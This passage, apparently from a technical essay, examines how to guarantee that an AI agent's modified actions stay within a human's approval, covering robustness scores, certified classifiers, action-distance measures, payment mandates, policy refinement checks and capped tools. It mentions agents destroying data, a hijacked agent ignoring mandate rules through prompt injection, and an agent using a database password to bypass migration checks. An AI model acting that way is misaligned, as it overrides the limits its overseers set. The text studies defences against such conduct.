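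- For environment robustness, the tools used different parameter names, date formats or field orders.
- For prompt robustness, the agents received five paraphrases of each instruction.

Most models scored close to the maximum on the first two, but prompt robustness varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures but have trouble with a reworded prompt. Most of the simulated failures were visible, like the failed call in the shop experiment, so the high scores for fault robustness don't show that agents would notice a plausible false value.

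Each robustness score is the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. An agent that normally solves 70 of 100 tasks would score 1 if it solved 70 when disturbed, even if 20 of those were tasks it normally fails. A high score shows that the average success rate falls little, if at all, under disturbance, but the agent's individual choices may still change.

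Repeating a task exposes some of these changes. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the temperature set to zero for models that allow it. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Scores were low for all the models. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

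The most common violations in the customer-service tasks were wrong charges and refunds. Serious violations were rare, and the newest models had the fewest. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. An approver has the same reason to be wary of average robustness.

### Certificates that keep a verdict the same

An agent's developer could add a second model that reads each proposed action and answers "approve" or "reject". If that model had a certificate like those for text classifiers, it might seem to provide the guarantee an executor needs.

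In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained the first models that were provably robust to a large family of word replacements. They calculated limits on how far any combination of replacements could move a model's internal values, and trained the models to keep the worst case small. On film reviews, these models stayed 75 percent accurate when an attacker chose the replacements, compared with 8 percent for ordinary models.

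Randomized smoothing needs no access to the model's internal values. *SAFER* (2020) applies it to word replacements. A program makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces words in each with synonyms, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. An attacker's replacements only partly change the mixture of random copies. Suppose they can change each answer's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points. If "approve" wins by 65 percent to 35, it will still have at least 55 percent after any such replacement. This is the action-margin inequality with a gap of 30 points that can shrink by at most 20.

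These methods prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every permitted variant of a text, but they assume that this answer is right for all of them. *SAFER* assumes that every permitted variant has the same meaning for a human reader. More recent work, such as *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), still requires the classifier to give the original answer for every variant in its synonym sets.

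Replacing words in a text often changes its meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-replacement methods for attacking a text classifier. Using human ratings and a probability calculation, they concluded that between 96 and 99 percent of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. The attacks targeted an uncertified model, so the figures don't apply directly to the synonym sets used in certificates, but they show that a classifier may have a good reason to change its answer after a supposedly harmless edit.

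#### Too sensitive or not sensitive enough

When an input changes slightly, a classifier can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the true answer stays the same, or excessively invariant, keeping its answer when the true answer changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* shows that preventing excessive sensitivity can cause excessive invariance.

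In one of its examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but classifiers trained to ignore small changes still read it as a 3. The classifier that agreed with people on only 12 percent of the images altered by hand had a certificate that covered 87 percent of the original test images. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the same answer for images that no longer showed the same digit.

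The tradeoff depends on the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different true answer. If the certified radius is larger than this distance, the classifier must give both inputs the same answer, so at least one answer is wrong. A smaller radius avoids this mistake, but the classifier may still change its answer after harmless edits outside the radius. A single space can make the `rm` command harmful, so no radius avoids both failures for that command.

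Text classifiers show the same problem. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) replaced one word in a sentence with its opposite and looked for cases where the classifier kept its original answer, which it calls "obstinate" examples. The method is imperfect because some replacements don't change the correct answer. According to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023), this research found that models trained to resist ordinary attacks were vulnerable to obstinate examples.

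For an approval model, excessive invariance can be more dangerous than excessive sensitivity. An overly sensitive model rejects some harmless changes and sends them to a person, but an overly invariant one might approve "We are now accepting your offer" because its user had approved "We are not accepting your offer". If a certificate covers every one-letter edit of the sentence the user approved, the model is certain to make this mistake.

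Certificates of this kind would be more useful for the instructions an agent receives. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same action, but agents sometimes respond to such equivalent requests with different actions. A proof that the agent chooses the same action for every request on a list of equivalents would address this weakness, though someone would still have to check that the requests are equivalent.

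Both kinds of failure could be avoided with a distance that always puts inputs with the same true answer closer together than inputs with different answers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* proves that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. For actions, this is because a program with that distance could judge any new action by checking whether it was closer to one the approver had accepted or to one she had rejected.

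## Whether a better measure of distance between actions can be found

A perfect distance would have to solve the approver's whole problem, but an executor could manage with an imperfect one as long as its mistakes were all on the cautious side. Nobody designed edit distance to measure harm, so the empty certificate for the `rm` command may only show that edit distance is the wrong measure. A useful replacement would have to meet three conditions:

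- The executor can compute it before acting.
- It is small for ordinary repairs, such as a later start time or a different room.
- It is never small when the change makes the effect unacceptable.

A useful measure of distance between actions must be computable before the agent acts, place harmful changes far away, and keep repairs close enough to be allowed. Any two of these requirements are easy to meet. A rule that puts every two different actions infinitely far apart is easy to compute and keeps harmful changes at a distance, but it allows no repairs. A rule that puts all actions at distance zero is also easy to compute and allows every repair, but it allows every harmful change too. Comparing the outcomes afterwards would separate repairs from harmful changes, but too late to prevent the harm.

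### Counting changed steps

Researchers in automated planning have long compared whole plans. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, studied whether a planning program should plan again from scratch or adapt its old plan when the world differs from what that plan assumed. They argued that the new plan should stay similar to the old one. Their program for adapting plans produced more similar plans than replanning did, and was more efficient.

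Their measure counts the steps that two plans don't share:

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

Here π is the old plan, π′ is the new one, and π \ π′ contains the steps of π that are missing from π′. A step that occurs twice counts twice.

An executor can compute D in advance, but D doesn't separate repairs from harmful changes. For example, the manager's plan is to read the calendars, book B-204 for 14:00 and send the invitations. If the executor books 14:20 and corrects the invitations to match, it removes two steps and adds two, so D is 4. If it keeps the booking but also sends the invitations, with a confidential agenda, to the firm's customers, it removes one step and adds one, so D is only 2 and the leak counts as closer to the approved plan than the repair.

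The formula also ignores order. "Back up the database, then wipe the disk" and "wipe the disk, then back up the database" contain the same steps, so D is zero. Other researchers find the longest sequence of steps that two plans share in the same order and count the steps left over in both, which gives 2 for the reversed plan. But under that measure too, replacing one step gives a distance of 2 whatever the new step does.

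These measures work well in planning because the planner uses them only to choose among plans that have already passed a check. It has a model of what each action requires and changes, and it accepts a new plan only if the plan reaches the goal in that model. Choosing a similar plan then spares the people who checked the old plan from studying a very different one. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), Fox and colleagues took the word "stability" by analogy from control theory, where a stable system stays near its intended behaviour after a small disturbance, but their sense of the word requires only that the new plan's steps be similar to the old plan's.

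*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) counts the modifications a plan makes instead of the steps that have changed in it. This comes closer to measuring harm, and it would put the `rm` command with the stray space far from the approved one if the project had thousands of files. But the count can still be low for a harmful action, since giving everyone in a company access to the payroll file may modify only one entry in a table.

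### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings are an obvious candidate because they are meant to reflect meaning. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" share few words, but a good embedding model places them near each other. Rewordings like this are among the changes an executor would most like to make freely.

But embeddings also tend to reflect topic, and a sentence usually has the same topic as its negation. General-purpose embedding models often place pairs like "Ship the order" and "Do not ship the order" close together. A developer could train a model to keep such pairs apart, but training can't supply facts that the text doesn't contain. An embedding of the call that deleted PocketOS's database can't reflect what the volume held unless the agent's context includes that information and the model embeds it too.

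Some recent papers on agents assume that embeddings are smooth enough. *Agent-Omit* calls its assumption "semantic Lipschitz continuity", in which a constant K limits how fast the reward can change between trajectories (the records of everything an agent thinks, does and observes). The appendix includes a proof, but it mainly restates the assumption and describes it as standard in representation learning.

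The assumption supports a theorem about an agent that learns which parts of its context to omit. The theorem compares the agent's learned policy with the best possible one:

1. By the assumption, the average rewards of the two policies differ by at most K · W. Here W is the average distance that trajectories would have to move to turn one policy's mix of trajectories into the other's.
2. Under a further condition on the embedding space, W is at most ε · √KL. KL is a standard measure of how differently the two policies distribute probability, and ε is a constant.
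3. The average rewards therefore differ by at most K · ε · √KL.

The larger K is, the less useful this bound is. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more gives no information. If one trajectory succeeds, another fails, and their embeddings are 0.01 apart, K is at least 100. With ε = 1, the bound is then below 1 only if KL is below 0.0001.

The experiments measure accuracy and token use, not K. In a simulated online shop, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 6.9 to 23.6 percent and cut its average token use from 16,741 to 8,764, which is useful whether or not the assumption holds. A preliminary experiment in the same shop gives reason to doubt that small omissions always have small effects. The researchers deleted the agent's reasoning at a single turn and let it continue. Deletions in the middle of a task often did no harm and could improve accuracy, while deletions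 at the first or last turns reduced it.

#### Plans as paths through a space of tools

Huang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tools as Continuous Flow for Evolving Agentic Reasoning*, go further and treat a plan as a continuous path. Their system, FlowAgent, gives each tool an embedding based on its description and usage constraints. It generates a path through the embedding space and converts points on the path into tools. The closer a tool's embedding is to a point, the more likely that tool is to be chosen. FlowAgent then runs the first tool and replans using the result.

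Their theorems need four assumptions:

- Replacing one tool with another raises the planning risk by at most C times the distance between their embeddings.
- At each point of an expert's path, the right tool is nearer than any other by at least some margin Δ.
- A plan's utility is Lipschitz in both the path and the agent's context.
- Feedback shrinks existing errors at each step, although new errors may be added.

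Huang and colleagues state that their results hold only under these conditions. The margin Δ works like the gap between a model's two highest-scoring options. If the generated point is less than Δ/2 from where it should be, the right tool is still the nearest. When only the average error η is known, the chance that the nearest tool is wrong is at most 2η/Δ. For example, with an average error of 0.05 and a margin of 0.4, that chance is at most 25 percent.

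This bound limits how often the agent picks the wrong tool, but not how much harm the wrong tool does. The theorem on plan utility accounts for harm with a separate constant, B, the most that changing one tool can alter the utility. B could be as large as the value of the whole plan even if the tools have similar descriptions, as may be the case for a tool that archives customer records and one that deletes them. The continuous path therefore doesn't remove the jump in utility. The theorem multiplies B by a limit on the probability of choosing a wrong tool, which can make the average loss small but doesn't protect any single run.

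Another theorem limits the error on an unfamiliar tool to at most the error on the nearest familiar one, plus C times an upper bound on the distance between them. If `archive_records` is new and `delete_records` is its nearest familiar neighbour, the theorem is useful only if C is small, so an approver would want someone to show that it is.

The experiments give good evidence that embeddings help an agent choose tools. With Qwen2.5-7B, FlowAgent succeeded in 76.4 percent of cases, against 65.7 percent for a model with ordinary training. FlowAgent's planning accuracy was 78 percent on tools it hadn't seen in training. However, a call counts as a success if the agent picks the right tool and the call runs, so a refund for a valid but wrong order could count. The argument values matched the reference in only 59.3 percent of calls.

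The embedding represents only the tool, and a separate part of the system fills in the arguments, so two payments made with the same tool are at distance zero even if they go to different people. In the shop tasks, FlowAgent succeeded in 70 percent of initial lookups and 77 percent of detailed ones, but in only 35 percent of database operations. When the researchers supplied the right tool for these operations, success rose to 71 percent.

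### Defining distance by effect

Since the approver cares about effects, we could define the distance between two actions as the difference between their scores:

d(a, b) = |V(a) − V(b)|

If the distance between two actions is the difference between their scores V, the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the certified radius equals the margin m. Every ordinary repair with a similar score is close, and every unacceptable action is further away than m. But the executor needs V(a′) to compute the distance to an altered action a′, and once it has V(a′), it can compare that score with the threshold and doesn't need a distance.

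A less circular approach builds the distance from simpler facts about what happens next. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) does this for finite Markov decision processes. These models have a finite list of states and give, for each state and action, an immediate reward and the probability of moving to each next state.

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. This is too strict for most purposes, since changing a probability from 0.500 to 0.501 can make two practically identical states count as different. Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between states s and t:

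d(s, t) = the maximum, over all actions a, of c_R · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P(t, a))

The r terms are the immediate rewards, and the P terms are the probabilities of the next states. The weights c_R and c_T are positive and add up to at most 1. W measures how much probability must move between states, and how far, to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Moving an amount p from state u to state v adds p × d(u, v), and W is the smallest possible total.

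The distance d appears on both sides of the formula, so a program computes it in rounds, starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula once per round. After n rounds, the error is at most c_T to the power n.

The distance also limits differences in long-term value. Let V* be the best total reward obtainable from a state, with rewards in each period counting γ times as much as those in the period before. If γ is at most c_T, then

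c_R · |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t),

so V* has a Lipschitz constant of 1/c_R.

#### The deleted project again

This distance handles the `rm` command well. Suppose an intact project yields a reward of 1 in every period, a lost project yields 0, and the only available action is to carry on. Let γ = c_T = 0.9 and c_R = 0.1.

The intact and lost states differ in reward by 1, and each leads back to itself. The distance x between them therefore satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.9x, so x is 1. A third state, in which the project is gone but a backup exists, earns nothing for one period. The project then returns with probability 0.95 and is otherwise lost for good. This state's distance from the intact state is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.05 · 1 = 0.145.

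The intact project has a value of 10, the lost one 0, and the one with a backup 8.55. The Lipschitz constant is 10, so states at a distance of 0.145 can differ in value by at most 1.45, which is exactly the difference between 10 and 8.55. Deleting the `build` folder itself, instead of only its contents, leaves a state as good as the intended one and at distance zero from it. This measure therefore distinguishes that harmless change from the stray space, which edit distance couldn't do.

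An executor needs a lot of information to compute this distance. Ferns and colleagues assume a fixed, known model with all its states, probabilities and rewards. Someone has to supply rewards that reflect what the approver cares about. The computing time also grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states take more than 10,000 times as long. A faster version takes time that grows with the third power, which is still far too slow when the states are the possible contents of an ordinary disk.

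With a complete model, the executor could also calculate the value of the altered action directly, which takes less work than computing distances between all pairs of states. Ferns and colleagues wanted the distances so they could merge similar states and make large models smaller. Their distance tolerates small errors in the model's probabilities, but it can't correct for something missing from the model, such as the junctions that linked a test copy to a live project.

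Their formula also compares the same action in both states. If two payment screens are identical except that "approve" and "cancel" have swapped places, the formula may assign them a large distance, although a user who can see the labels would do equally well with either. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden later developed a distance that accounts for similarity between actions and gives a tighter limit on the difference in value. It still compares states of a Markov decision process, so an executor would need the same kind of model to use it.

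### Simulating the effect

An executor can often predict an action's effects without a complete model. It can run the action on a copy of the data, or use a tool that can list its planned changes before making them, as Terraform does. The distance between two actions could then be the difference between their lists of effects.

If two actions have identical lists of effects, and the lists include everything the approver cares about, their scores must be equal and no Lipschitz constant is needed. Adding a second space after `-rf` in the `rm` command is safe by this test. An ordinary repair, however, is meant to change the effect, so the lists will differ. The length of the lists is then a poor guide to the difference in scores. One extra deleted file might be a temporary file or the only copy of a contract, so the executor again needs to know how much the approver values each item.

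Simulation also depends on what the executor can find out about the real system. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an operation that a server completes just before its response is lost. If the operation is a payment, the agent sees the same timeout whether or not the payment went through, so it can't tell from the timeout alone whether retrying would make the missing payment or pay a second time.

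Wang uses the term "operational ambiguity" for cases where two histories look the same to the agent but no next action is safe in both. A distance that the agent computes from what it can see must have the same value in both histories. If that value is small for a retry, the guarantee permits a double payment in one history, and if it is large, the guarantee blocks a necessary repair in the other. A more capable model might guess better, but it couldn't be right in both cases from the same information.

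To measure how much this matters, Wang kept the task, the server's behaviour, the fault and the language model the same and changed only the interface. Three models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The outcomes came from the system's actual final state, not from the agent's own report. Richer interfaces reduced three kinds of error:

| Situation | Change to the interface | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
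| An operation succeeds but its response is lost | Handles the effects of repeated requests | 56.9 percentage points fewer duplicate effects |
| Data or permissions change before the agent acts | Checks conditions before making a change | 50.0 points fewer unsafe changes |
| A tool reports the wrong outcome | Lets the agent check the result | 27.8 points fewer wrong final claims |

The benefit of checking the result varied a lot between models. The figures show that the same model can be much safer when it gets better information or when the server prevents a repeated action from doing harm. They don't measure how often these faults occur in practice, because Wang designed the tests to trigger them, mostly in synthetic systems. A simulator that starts from out-of-date data would have the same problem as the agents in the second row, because it could correctly predict an action's effect on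 a state the system is no longer in.

People are harder to copy than databases. A language model could play a supplier and predict the reply to an email, but an executor would have no proof that the real supplier would react the same way.

### Which arguments have a natural scale

For some arguments, a good distance already exists. Changing a price of €100 to €101 or to €900 alters one digit in either case, so both changes have an edit distance of 1. In euros, the distances are 1 and 800. Other one-character changes have no such scale:

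| Argument | One-character change | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 to 101 euros | 1 euro |
| Price | 100 to 900 euros | 800 euros |
| Start time | 14:00 to 14:20 | 20 minutes |
| Folder path | `/srv/app1` to `/srv/app2` | No natural scale |
| Unix file permissions | `640` to `644` | No natural scale, but every user can now read the file |
| Condition in a delete command | `id = 4` to `id > 4` | No natural scale |

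This suggests measuring only the arguments that have a scale and requiring the rest to stay the same. Suppose a manager approves an order for chairs at €100 each with delivery in 14 days. Her score for it is 0.9 and her threshold is 0.6. Each extra euro lowers the score by at most 0.01, and each extra day by at most 0.05, whatever the other value is. If only the price and the delivery time change, the distance is

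d = 0.01 · (change in euros) + 0.05 · (change in days),

with both changes counted as positive. If anything else changes, the distance is infinite. L is 1 and the certified radius is 0.3. A price of €110 with delivery two days late has a distance of 0.2, so the executor can accept it. A price of €900 has a distance of 8, and a different seller is infinitely far away.

A higher price and a later delivery use up the same margin. The executor could accept €130 with delivery on time, or €100 with delivery six days late, because each has a distance of 0.3. Accepting both changes together could lower the score to 0.3, half of what the manager requires. Separate limits of €130 and 20 days would wrongly allow that combination.

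Measuring each argument on its own scale would also have caught Mizuho's order for J-Com shares. The intended and actual prices differed by 609,999 yen, and the quantities by 609,999 shares.

#### Numbers that don't measure anything

Account numbers, booking numbers and file permissions are written in digits but aren't amounts. A tool may declare both a price and a booking number as integers, so an executor can't rely on the declared type to tell which is a quantity. Someone who knows the tool has to mark which arguments are quantities and what units they are in.

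Real quantities can have special values too. In some programs, a time limit of 0 means no limit, so lowering it from 1 second to 0 removes a protection instead of tightening it. Outside circumstances can also set a sharp limit, as with the client who will call at exactly two o'clock or the bank account that covers €100 but not €101. Distance has a natural scale in all these cases, but the approver still has to know the range over which her score changes slowly.

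#### Names that stand for something measurable

The distance between some names can be measured by comparing the things they refer to. For rooms B-204 and B-205, a catalogue might list the seats, equipment and floor. An executor could compare those details and accept a room one floor up with the same equipment and at least as many seats. This works only if the catalogue is correct and includes everything the manager cares about. If she chose B-204 because its door locks, and the catalogue doesn't mention locks, the new room could look almost identical in the catalogue and still be unsuitable.

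The same approach is less useful for people, files and permissions. Two colleagues may have the same job title, salary and office, but only one may be allowed to read a particular report. A flag is often either on or off. Permission scopes at least have an order, since access to one folder is narrower than access to the whole disk, but the order doesn't show how much worse the wider access is.

Prices, quantities, durations and dates can therefore have a real margin, as long as they stay within a range the approver can vouch for and the rest of the action and the relevant state of the system don't change. Rooms, products and other things with reliable descriptions can sometimes have one too. If room B-204 is taken, an executor may be able to move the meeting by twenty minutes or use a similar room next door, but closeness to the approved action can't justify sending the invitations to someone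 new.

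## Guarantees that do not rely on closeness

Suppose an agent has approval to make a nightly backup with this action:

`backup(source="/srv/data", dest="/mnt/backup1")`

One night the disk at `/mnt/backup1` is full, so the executor proposes using `/mnt/backup2` instead. The two paths differ by one character, but that doesn't show whether the new folder is suitable. It might be on an identical spare disk, but it might also be open to everyone in the company or hold the only copy of another team's records.

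The approver could avoid measuring distance by deciding beforehand which actions her approval covers. It might cover one exact action, a list of actions, or every action that permits no more than the approved one. As long as she would accept everything it covers, nobody needs to know how fast V changes. Engineers can also limit how much damage any single action can do, which helps even when an executor goes beyond its approval.

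### Approving one exact action

Under exact binding, an approval covers a single action, and any change voids it. European banks do this for many online payments. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires the bank to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate an authentication code specific to both. The bank may accept the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to. If either changes, the payer has to approve the payment again.

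The regulation's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), allows banks to use one-time passwords, digital signatures or similar methods. For example, the payer's phone could compute the code from a secret key, the amount and the account number. The bank repeats the calculation for the payment it receives and makes the payment only if the codes match. Cryptographers design such functions so that a tiny change in the input gives an unrelated output, the opposite of a small Lipschitz constant. The bank can therefore detect a change of one cent as reliably as a change of payee.

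The code protects only the details that go into it. For a batch of payments, it must be specific to the total amount and the payees, according to a question on the website of the European Banking Authority (EBA). Suppose a firm approves a batch that pays one supplier €900 and another €100. Swapping the amounts changes neither the total nor the payees, so a code computed only from those would still be valid.

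Exact binding can't correct an approval that was wrong from the start, such as approval of a payment to an account number that an agent made up. A separate check that compares the payee's name with the account number can catch some of these errors. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would extend this check to all credit transfers. The Council of the EU adopted its position on the regulation on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* gives 14 December as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote and mid-2029 as the expected start of the wider name check.

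#### Saved plans

Binding a command's arguments isn't enough, because the state of the system matters too. Terraform lets an engineer save a plan, review it and apply it later, but only if Terraform's records haven't changed in the meantime. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains the check. Every snapshot of the records has a "lineage", which identifies the series it belongs to, and a "serial", a number that rises with each new snapshot. Terraform stores both in the saved plan and applies the plan only if both exactly match those of the latest snapshot.

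The configuration must also match. Satish B (2026), in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply*, quotes the error message that appears when a plan and the current configuration rely on different external components.

Some refusals to apply a plan protect nobody. In the thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user reports that a plan seemed to go stale when only the modification date of Terraform's records had changed. A reply explains that Terraform checks only whether the snapshots are identical, so even a trivial difference makes the plan stale. The engineer then has to make and review a new plan.

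Terraform can also miss changes that matter, because its records are separate from the resources they describe. If someone alters a database through the hosting company's website, the serial stays the same until Terraform updates its records.

#### Prisma 8's marker

In Prisma's own account of its product, Madden explains how Prisma 8 applies exact binding to databases. Each database has a marker that records the current version of its table structure. A migration, a scripted change to that structure, specifies its starting version and the version it produces. If the marker doesn't match the starting version, the migration stops before changing anything.

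Each step of a migration also has its own checks. A step that adds a phone-number column confirms beforehand that the column is missing and afterwards that it exists. If the second check fails, the migration aborts and leaves the database as it was. If the migration runs again, Prisma skips any step whose result is already in place, so an executor that lost the response to its first attempt can retry without repeating the change.

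Prisma 8 also narrows consent to data loss. Passing the older `--accept-data-loss` flag meant accepting any loss the command might cause. The `-y` flag covers only the destructive operations listed in the current plan, such as dropping a particular column.

Madden's claim that a migration aimed at the wrong database will be refused is true if the two databases are at different versions. If a test database and a live one are at the same version, their markers match, and by Madden's description the migration would run on either. Madden acknowledges that an agent with the database's password can open its own connection and bypass every check, and that Prisma can then report the change only afterwards. Prisma is planning a service that runs migrations remotely, so that an agent wouldn't need the password.

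With exact binding, the executor in the backup example has to stop and ask about the second folder. If the approver is asleep, the company goes a night without a backup, so refusing a change can do harm too.

### Approving a list

The approver could avoid that problem by approving several folders in advance, such as `/mnt/backup1`, `/mnt/backup2` and `/mnt/backup3`, with a limit of 500 GB and a rule against overwriting files. The executor can then switch to the second folder without waking her. The folders can differ in any way, provided that she would accept each of them. The list should identify the disks as well as their paths, because a path can later lead somewhere else, as the junctions did.

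The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets shoppers approve a set of purchases in this way. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in, is now developing it further. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed authorisation a "mandate". When the user is present, she signs a closed mandate, which covers one final basket of goods. The mandate contains a hash of the basket, a short value that would no longer match if anything in the basket changed. When she is away, the process has more steps:

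1. Before leaving, the user signs an open mandate, which lists constraints on the purchase. She does this on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant signs the final basket.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate for that basket and sends it along with the open one.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase meets every constraint. They must use ordinary code for this, not a language model.

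The constraints can limit merchants, payees, products, dates and amounts. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user wants one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. Only two baskets are acceptable, one for each shoe color. A basket with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does one without socks.

The check is harder when requirements overlap. Suppose one requirement accepts red or blue shoes, another accepts only red, and the basket holds one pair of each. A simple program might use the red pair for the first requirement, find no red pair left for the second, and reject a valid basket. AP2's documentation suggests a maximum-flow calculation, which finds a valid way to match items to requirements whenever one exists.

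A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. An agent that can make 12 payments of up to $100 each can spend $1,200. AP2 therefore has a separate budget constraint. The program that checks it adds the new payment to all earlier ones under the same mandate and refuses the payment if the total would exceed the budget. This requires a running total, which a merchant that sees only its own sale can't keep.

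A related risk is that an agent reuses a mandate for a second purchase. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a receipt showing that the previous one failed. But AP2's documentation treats every agent as a potential attacker, because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks a model into following someone else's instructions. A hijacked agent might ignore the rule, so the companies that check mandates would need their own record of which ones an agent has already used.

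### Approving anything that permits no more

An approver can't list an option she hasn't thought of. She could instead allow any change that lets neither the agent nor anyone else do anything new. Computer scientists call this refinement. One system refines another if it can do only things the other can do. If the approver would accept every possible run of the original system, she would accept every run of the refined one, because each is also a run of the original.

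Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing company, offers an automated check of this kind for access policies, the rules for who may do what in a customer's account. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets a user start and stop only servers whose owner label matches her username. A new version allows the same actions without that condition. It is shorter, but it lets her stop other people's servers, so it fails the check.

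The check determines whether the new policy would allow any request that the old one would refuse. The software uses automated reasoning to cover all possible requests at once instead of trying them one by one. Harrison and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns where a right might end up after any sequence of further grants, while the AWS check compares two fixed policies.

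For the same reason, the comparison doesn't follow chains of grants. AWS describes a developer allowed to create roles, which are bundles of permissions. The developer could create a role for a server that lets the server pass a more powerful role to another service. To prevent this, a security team can write a reference policy that forbids passing sensitive roles and compare every new policy with it. The check enforces the limit, but a person must first recognise that the permission is dangerous.

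Teams can also list critical actions that no policy may allow. In an AWS example, a proposed change adds the permission `dynamodb:Delete*`. The change fails because the wildcard covers deleting whole database tables, which is on the list.

An executor could use these results by applying a change that passes and asking about one that fails. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) similarly recommends that security teams approve conforming policies automatically and review the rest more closely. AWS explains that in some later checks, a failure means the policy *might* grant the access, so a policy fails if there is any doubt. When a new policy fails the comparison in the web editor, the software highlights the statement that grants new access, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. AWS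 charges for each comparison.

Refinement also has an advantage over distance when a policy changes repeatedly. If each of ten policies permits no more than the one before, the tenth permits no more than the first. These changes use up no margin, unlike the two moves of the manager's meeting.

For the backup, the executor could compare who can read, change or delete files in each folder. Suppose Dana and Lee can read `/mnt/backup1`. If only Dana can read `/mnt/backup2`, the new folder passes. If Sam can also read it, the new folder fails. But the new folder could also permit too little. If the program that restores lost files can't read `/mnt/backup2`, the company can't use the backup to recover them. A policy that grants no access passes every check for new access, so the approver also has to specify what must remain possible.

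#### Why refinement can reveal a secret

Refinement doesn't always preserve confidentiality. Suppose a manager lets an agent hold each job interview in either B-204 or B-205, and the agent starts putting shortlisted candidates in B-204 and everyone else in B-205. The manager allowed all of these bookings, so the new behaviour refines what she approved. But a candidate who knows the pattern can tell from her room whether she is on the shortlist. If either room had been possible for any candidate, she couldn't have worked this out from her room.

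The argument for refinement works for requirements that apply to each run separately, such as "never book a room that is too small". Secrecy depends on what else could have happened, so it is a requirement on a whole set of runs. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called such requirements "hyperproperties". Refinement preserves some of them, but it may not preserve a secret that depends on several outcomes being possible, because it can remove some of those outcomes.

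### Making effects gradual by design

Engineers can build tools that limit the damage from a mistake whether or not it resembles an approved action. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, Amazon did this after an outage of its Simple Storage Service (S3), which stores files for many websites and apps.

On 28 February 2017, the S3 team was investigating why its billing system was slow. At 9:37 am Pacific time, an authorised employee following an established procedure ran a command to remove a few servers from a part of S3 that handles billing. One input was wrong, and the command removed many more servers than intended.

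Two other S3 subsystems relied on those servers. The index subsystem tracks the location of every object in the region, and S3 needs it to read, list, save or delete anything. The placement subsystem finds room for new objects and can't work without the index. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart.

AWS had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. Restarting them and checking their data took longer than the company expected. The index began to handle some requests at 12:26 pm and recovered fully at 1:18. Saving new files didn't work normally until 1:54, more than four hours after the command. Several other AWS services that relied on S3 also failed. For the first two hours, the company couldn't update its public status page properly because the update software depended on S3 too.

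AWS had designed S3 to lose a significant number of servers with little or no effect on customers, so removing a few more or a few fewer would normally have made little difference. But beyond some point, the effect became severe very quickly.

Afterwards, AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to stop before any subsystem falls below its minimum capacity. An employee can still type the wrong number, but the tool no longer carries out the full removal. The minimum works like a control barrier function, which stops a machine's margin from falling below zero. AWS also sped up its work to divide the index into smaller parts, called cells, so that a failure would affect less of the service and recovery would be faster.

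#### What a cap guarantees

Suppose a tool can delete at most k items in one step, and losing any one item lowers the approval score by at most w. Then n steps lower the score by at most n · k · w. If the score starts m above the threshold, it cannot fall below the threshold within m/(k · w) steps. This bound holds for anything the tool can do, so there is no need to compare its actions with an approved one.

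For example, suppose a folder holds 10,000 customer photos, the approver could tolerate losing 100 of them, and the tool deletes at most 20 per step. The guarantee then covers five steps. An executor stuck in a loop that runs one step per second would use up those steps in five seconds and empty the folder in a little over eight minutes.

A cap per step therefore needs either a cap on the total or enough time for someone to intervene. If the tool waits an hour between steps and an employee checks the folder every four hours, a faulty loop deletes about 80 photos before she can stop it. Railway likewise delays deleting volumes by 48 hours, which helps only if the customer notices the mistake in that time.

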